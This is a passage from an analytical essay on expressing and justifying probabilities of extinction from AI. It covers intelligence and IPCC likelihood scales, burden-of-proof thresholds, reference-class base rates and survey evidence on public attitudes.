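*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the current rules for US intelligence analysts. Analysts must keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence, and may not state both in the same sentence. They also may not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar likelihood scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) allows authors to use the scale for single events and to base their estimates on expert judgement.

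| Term | Kent | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Lowest term above "impossible" | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

These scales are badly suited to describing the risk of extinction. The AI experts' median of 3% would count as "almost no chance" in an American intelligence report, although a 3% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 240 million deaths on average. The superforecasters' 0.38% would fall below the scale's lowest range. The same problem arose in 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant about 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

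Practice also differs from the written rules. A commentator in The Cipher Brief says that analysts rarely use the American scale and find it cumbersome. So official standards show what governments consider a reasonable way to state a probability, but they are weaker evidence of how governments make decisions.

### When official bodies refuse to give a number

Official bodies also decline to give probabilities, for reasons that AI sceptics can cite. Kent wanted analysts to say only that an event was "possible" when the evidence could not support any odds. The word would alert readers to make contingency plans, unless analysts used it so often that readers stopped noticing it. IPCC authors may state a likelihood only if they have high confidence in it. If there is little evidence and experts disagree, they are supposed to describe the evidence and the disagreement without giving a figure. A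 panel that applied these rules to extinction caused by AI would probably not publish a percentage.

Mastrandrea and colleagues add that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. This contradicts Alexander's advice to start at 50% when totally ignorant.

The IPCC is especially cautious about assigning probabilities to human choices. In slides for climate negotiators, the IPCC (2023) said that nobody can define the likelihood of an individual emissions scenario. It therefore gives probabilities for how much the world will warm if emissions follow a certain path, but none for the path itself. American analysts would not hesitate to give probabilities for a foreign government's energy policy. One good reason for the difference is that the IPCC's readers are the governments that will choose the emissions path, whereas Stalin was not the intended reader of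 the 1951 report.

Other climate researchers do estimate the likelihood of emissions scenarios, because they think some risk calculations require it. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the scenarios with simulations of the economy and concludes that the one with the highest emissions is unlikely after 2050. Anyone who finds that result reassuring has accepted a probability for what humanity will decide over several decades. They can still doubt a probability estimate for the AI treaty, but not on the ground that collective choices have no probabilities.

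The IPCC warns in its slides that deep uncertainty about a scenario is not the same as a low likelihood, so its refusal to give a number does not support the view that AI is safe. Lohn (2026) takes a similar position on AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, which accepts that there is little empirical evidence of catastrophic risk and recommends that policymakers use other ways of expressing uncertainty alongside probabilities.

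### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor openly defend one kind of unequal treatment. They list several reasons forecasters might exaggerate the risk from AI, and mention in a footnote that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate it. They leave those out because people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions on freedom, so the "burden of evidence" falls on those who want the restrictions. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

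Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a possible catastrophe, because wrongly dismissing one would do much more harm than a false alarm. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for the consequences of their mistakes, and that they should demand more evidence where a mistake would do more harm.

A burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A juror may think that a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty and still vote to acquit, and her vote doesn't mean that she has changed her mind about the 80%. We can separate the two judgements with a simple formula. Let *R* be the loss from restricting a technology that turns out to be harmless, and *C* the loss from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. If a restriction would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

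probability of danger > *R* / (*R* + *C*).

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then by the same formula a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If an AI catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold for restricting AI is 1/101, or about 1%. The AI experts' median estimate is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it.

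Only the left side of the formula is a probability. The right side is a matter of ethics and politics, because it depends on how much we value freedom, how bad extinction would be, and who should suffer if we make a mistake. Price's disagreement with the essay is mainly about the right side, so better forecasting would not settle it.

People make a mistake when they let the burden of proof change their probability estimate. A court that cross-examined only the prosecution's witnesses might be right to acquit if they performed badly, but it would have no basis for declaring the defendant innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor looked for errors in only one direction, so their essay can support the conclusion that nobody has justified a restriction, but it gives much less support to the suspicion that the true risk is lower than the estimates. Similarly, Price's argument can show that we should investigate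 the danger, but not that the danger is likely.

Governments already assign the burden of proof differently in different industries. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while most software companies can release a product without permission. Someone could consistently support the rule for medicines but not for AI, because a clinical trial can detect most side effects within a few years and no trial could show that an AI system will never cause extinction. But anyone who supports the rule for medicines cannot also hold that innovators should never have to prove that their products are safe.

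### Forecasts by sceptics

Sceptics who make forecasts have to meet their own standard. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard allows some forecasts about AI, and their own often meet it. In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they predict that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Although AI is new, they can base the first forecast on how quickly people adopted electricity and computers, and anyone can check the second.

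Their argument is weaker when their forecasts imply that extinction is unlikely. If AI takes decades to spread, people will have more time to notice and correct its faults. But the history of electricity provides little evidence about whether engineers could lose control of a superintelligent system, which is why they themselves refused to use past technologies as a reference class for extinction. The same objection applies to their claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

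Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to have a rough view of the probability of doom. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put it at only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold for optimism at about 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000. They were discussing what counts as optimism, not giving their own estimate, but the remark makes sense only if 15% and 0.015% are meaningfully different answers. Cowen's claim to be agnostic about AI has a similar problem, as we saw.

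People who worry about AI can be just as selective. Some dismiss the harmless record of past inventions, saying AI is unlike anything that came before, but then cite what humans did to less intelligent species as a warning. They need to explain why AI's novelty rules out the first comparison but not the second.

### Choosing a base rate

Alexander argues both sides of this dispute in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming and none has killed everyone, so the base rate of extinction is about 0%. On the other hand, a more intelligent human-like species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out each time, so the base rate is about 100%. Members of the online forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and recommend avoiding it.

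Neither 0% nor 100% is a sensible estimate from so few cases. A standard correction, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, adds one imaginary case of each kind. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* cases, its estimated probability next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for species. The estimates are still so far apart that the answer depends almost entirely on how much weight someone gives each class.

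| Weight on the record of species | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 47% |

The two sides still disagree after doing the arithmetic, but about how much weight to give each reference class rather than about the risk, so they have to argue about how well each class fits.

The species are a poor comparison for AI. *Homo habilis* did not design or train *Homo erectus*, or decide whether to switch it on. Some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones, which would hardly count as being wiped out. The inventions are a poor comparison too, because ploughs and steam engines could not make plans or resist being turned off. Also, if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so we would find a perfect record however high the risk had been. The record still provides some evidence, because an invention that killed half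 of humanity would have left survivors to report it, and no invention has done that.

Alexander concludes that anyone who relies on a base rate must argue for it. In the same essay, he estimates a 33% chance of extinction from AI, which he attributes to having thought about the question a lot. By the standard he sets for Cowen, readers are entitled to ask for the reasoning behind the 33%.

Deciding which cases to include before counting them can help us avoid choosing the reference class that gives the answer we want. Freitas Groff (2023) collected several sets of events, aiming for those we would plausibly have judged in advance to resemble an AI takeover. He presents the results as a starting point for readers to adjust. Someone could still write the rule for including cases with the answer in mind. For example, "products that companies sold for profit" would favour the optimists, and "newcomers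 that could outthink the locals" would favour the pessimists. But other people could see the rule and object to it.

### Whether people think about extinction differently

Yudkowsky suggested a psychological explanation for some of this in a 2008 paper on biases. He thought people may switch to a separate mode of thinking about disasters far larger than any in history, especially those that would end the human species. People who would never dream of hurting a child, he wrote, may hear about a risk of extinction and answer that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He offered this as an observation, which experiments would need to confirm.

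Surveys suggest that people may think about extinction from AI separately from their everyday concerns. According to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, 59% of American adults agreed with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but 68% said they worried at most a little in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction mobilised them least, behind themes such as jobs and children.

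There are simpler explanations for both results. Most people probably don't spend their days worrying about nuclear war either. They may respond more to a message about jobs because they find that danger more likely or know what they could do about it. The public also doesn't single out AI extinction for dismissal. In a YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. A later YouGov poll found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

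A 2019 experiment by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber comes closer. They asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people did not think the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, but more of them did when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term future. This suggests that people often overlook what is special about extinction unless someone points it out. But the experiment was about how bad people think extinction would be, and Yudkowsky's suggestion also concerns how they reason about whether it will happen.

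Researchers could test Yudkowsky's claim that people use a separate mode of thinking for extinction by giving three groups the same evidence about a danger. They would tell one group that it might kill a million people, another a billion, and the third everyone. If the third group asked for much more evidence, or refused more often to give a probability, the claim would have some support. The researchers would also need to vary the cause of the danger. If people reason just as strangely about extinction by asteroid as about extinction by AI, a separate mode of thinking can't explain why they treat AI differently from asteroids.
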